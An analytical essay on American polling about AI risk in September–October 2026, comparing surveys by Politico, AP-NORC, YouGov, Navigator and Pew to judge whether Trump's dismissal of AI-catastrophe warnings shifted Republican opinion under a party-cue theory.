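Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Trump's posts. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll published on 16 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, which finished its interviews the day before the accord. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll of voters published on 7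 October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports the latest and largest poll, by Pew. Figures in the table are percentages unless marked otherwise. The table lists Politico and Navigator as opt-in because that is how they usually recruit people.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in Goddard | Published 16 September | Opt-in | Real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63 | – | – |
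| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Opt-in | AI's risks are very serious | – | 53 | 29 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | Probability, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | Opt-in | Favourable view of AI | 46 | – | 54 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Political Wire | Published 7 October | Voters | Trump's administration and Congress don't take the risks seriously enough | Most | – | – |
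| Pew, in Park | 12–18 October | Probability, 5,273 adults | AI is moving too fast | Up on earlier | – | – |

Like Quinnipiac's result that month, the Politico figure does not show how likely people think a catastrophe is. More usefully, the poll also found that Americans were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put staying ahead first. A person can therefore accept that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose slowing it down.

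More than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, about ten days after President Trump called the warnings a hoax. This does not show that they rejected his claim, because he had denied that AI would take over the world, and people have other reasons to want it to slow down. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

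Another AP-NORC question was much closer to what Trump denied. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. The campaign had evidently not persuaded most Republicans that losing control of AI was too silly to think about. However, people could agree with this goal without giving anything up. When Fox News asked before September what AI regulation should put first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. In AP-NORC's survey, the parties differed more on competing with China, which mattered more to Republicans, and on protecting the environment, which mattered more to Democrats.

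The 24-point party gap in YouGov's poll is the largest in the table on a question about danger itself. Part of it may come from the wording, because people who agree that there is some risk can still disagree about whether it is "very serious". In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), published in July, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. But in Wisconsin's October 2025 survey, the parties were only 2 points apart on calling the risk high, so their disagreement about how serious it is may have grown since then.

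### What changed on repeated questions

Comparing AP-NORC's 64% with the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which comes from a February survey, does not show the effect of September, because the pollsters offered different answers. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%. A journalist could wrongly report from the 63% that seven months of alarming news had changed nothing, or from the 75% that the figure had fallen by 11 points.

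Only a question that the same pollster has repeated in the same way can show a change. Among these polls, only Navigator's question about whether people view AI favourably has figures for a party before and after. The table shows net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. The last row is a rough estimate for everyone who is not a Republican, and assumes Republicans are two-fifths of the sample.

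| Net favourability of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 | Change since September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | −9 | +1 | +10 |
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 | +16 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 | +22 |
| Everyone except Republicans (estimate) | – | −14 | −8 | +6 |

Republicans warmed to AI by 16 points in about a month, but that rise may overstate their response to the president because it began from an unusually low point in September. In October they were 2 points less favourable than in December. A Fox News poll in the spring also found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, close to Navigator's 55% in December and 54% in October, and well above its 47% in September.

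The September dip has two possible explanations. The warnings may have alarmed many Republicans, whom Trump then reassured, as Zaller's two-message model would predict. Or Navigator may have happened to interview unusually sceptical Republicans in September. If it questioned about 1,000 people each time, as it usually does, chance alone could easily produce a change of about 14 points among Republicans and 9 among all respondents. The observed changes were barely larger. The 22-point rise among older men is even less reliable, because the poll included fewer of them and pollsters tend to highlight the groups that moved most.

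The change among Democrats and independents matters more for the theory, because they had no reason to follow Trump and some would be expected to move away from him. Yet as a group they also seem to have become more favourable, by about 6 points. If so, a party cue could account for at most the other 10 points of the Republican rise. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a 10-point difference between the two groups' changes.

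For the other polls, the change within each party can't be calculated. YouGov says that concerns about AI are "rising quickly", but the 24-point gap between the Democrats (53%) and Republicans (29%) who called the risks very serious could have arisen in different ways. If the August figures had been 40% and 29%, only Democrats would have moved, and Trump's posts would have made no visible difference to Republicans. If they had been 53% and 42%, only Republicans would have moved. But a fall among Republicans alone would have reduced national concern, so it can't fully explain the gap if concern was rising. Independents, at 45%, were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, which hints that something particular to Republicans needs explaining, but independents may have been closer to Democrats all along.

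Pew's October survey is the best evidence on the public as a whole. It used a probability sample, with a margin of error of 1.5 points (Park, 2026, *Methodology*). After refusals and dropouts, only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered, which is normal for such panels but leaves room for errors that the margin doesn't cover. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative expectations about AI's effects on the environment and schools rose sharply, and young adults drove that rise. Neither subject featured much in the fight between Amodei and Trump, so that fight probably had little to do with a good part of the year's growing pessimism.

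The tables in the *Appendix* of Park (2026) break down the October answers, including those on whether AI will cause major harm to humans, by age but not by party. The age breakdown is relevant to Pew's finding about young people, but we can't tell from the survey whether Republicans became less worried after 14 September.

### Did the attacks increase worry?

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and asked whether calling effective altruism an enemy would neutralise it or give it its biggest platform yet. The second outcome is plausible, since some of Trump's followers may have first heard that AI might destroy humanity when he called the idea a hoax.

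The only evidence offered for this claim is the 63% in Politico's poll, which is poor evidence because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Politico published the poll two days after Trump's posts, so many of the interviews may have taken place before them. The figure also measures how many people think a catastrophe is possible, not how many oppose AI.

In Navigator's surveys, by contrast, AI became more popular between September and October. It would be just as hasty to conclude from this that the campaign had worked. The write-up dates the earlier survey only to "last month". If its interviews took place before 14 September, the period of the increase includes the last of the warnings as well as the president's whole response. If they took place afterwards, the dip happened despite his posts.

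Growing worry and growing favourability can both be real. Pew's comparison covers a much longer period than Navigator's, so concern may have climbed through the spring and summer, peaked in mid-September and then eased a little. People can also like a product and fear how it will develop. In Navigator's survey, 56% used AI at least weekly, up 7 points since December, while 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using it for purposes such as cyberattacks. I put more weight on Pew because its sample is much larger and random, and conclude that Americans became more pessimistic about AI during 2026. It is unknown whether the attacks on the warnings sped up or slowed this change.

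### Why the cause is hard to assign

The warnings and the denials reached the public at almost the same time. Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts were six days apart, and news reports about one usually described the other. In an early October poll by Navigator Research, 83% of Americans said they were hearing news about AI, and a third said they were hearing positive and negative stories equally. Anyone whose opinion changed that month had probably heard both sides, so polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the denials.

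The parties had also begun to diverge long before late September. Pew's gap in general concern had opened by June. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) dates the reversal on trust in government regulation to February or earlier, and YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. In the spring Fox News poll, 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, so at most 39% had a favourable one, and Republicans were already at least 14 points more favourable. Given these trends, one would expect a large party gap in late September even if Trump had posted nothing.

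As the election on 3 November approached, candidates argued about data centres, the AI super PACs advertised, and people had more reason than usual to answer polls as supporters of a party. A Republican who privately worries about AI may tell a pollster that the risks are not very serious, only because saying otherwise sounds like criticism of the president. That would widen the gap between the parties in the polls without changing what anyone believes.

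Interviewing the same people repeatedly would remove some of these difficulties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 of the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Interviewing them again after September would show whether Republicans who had been worried in the summer stopped worrying, and whether people who follow politics closely changed their views first. It would not separate the effect of Trump's posts from the effects of the accord or the campaign.

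### What survives of the theory of party cues

The boldest prediction is that a leader can change supporters' minds almost overnight, as Nixon did with Republican activists in 1971. The polls show no change that large. Most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Trump may have less authority on AI than on other subjects. In AP-NORC's survey, 31% of adults approved of his handling of it. Republicans, including people who lean towards the party, make up at least two-fifths of adults, so even if everyone who approved was a Republican, more than a fifth of Republicans did not approve. However, the polls don't report activists separately, and Zaller would expect activists to respond first.

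The evidence better fits a more modest prediction, that when warnings get a lot of coverage and one party's leaders reject them, worry can rise nationally while the party gap widens. Pew found rising national worry, YouGov found a 24-point party gap, and in the rough Navigator estimates the difference between Republicans and everyone else grew from about 13 points to 23. None of these results is strong, and earlier trends might have produced them all even if the president had no effect. This was not a hard test, though the prediction would have failed if Republicans had become more worried along with everyone else and closed the gap.

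The polls also fit the idea that leaders influence what their supporters want done more than what they believe about the danger. Republicans and Democrats had similar views on keeping AI under human control but differed widely on competing with China, the reason Trump gave most often for refusing to slow down. That difference may not be due only to Trump's influence. Voters could be persuaded by the argument that China will overtake the US whatever they think of him, and Republicans may have cared more about China than Democrats did before he connected it with AI.
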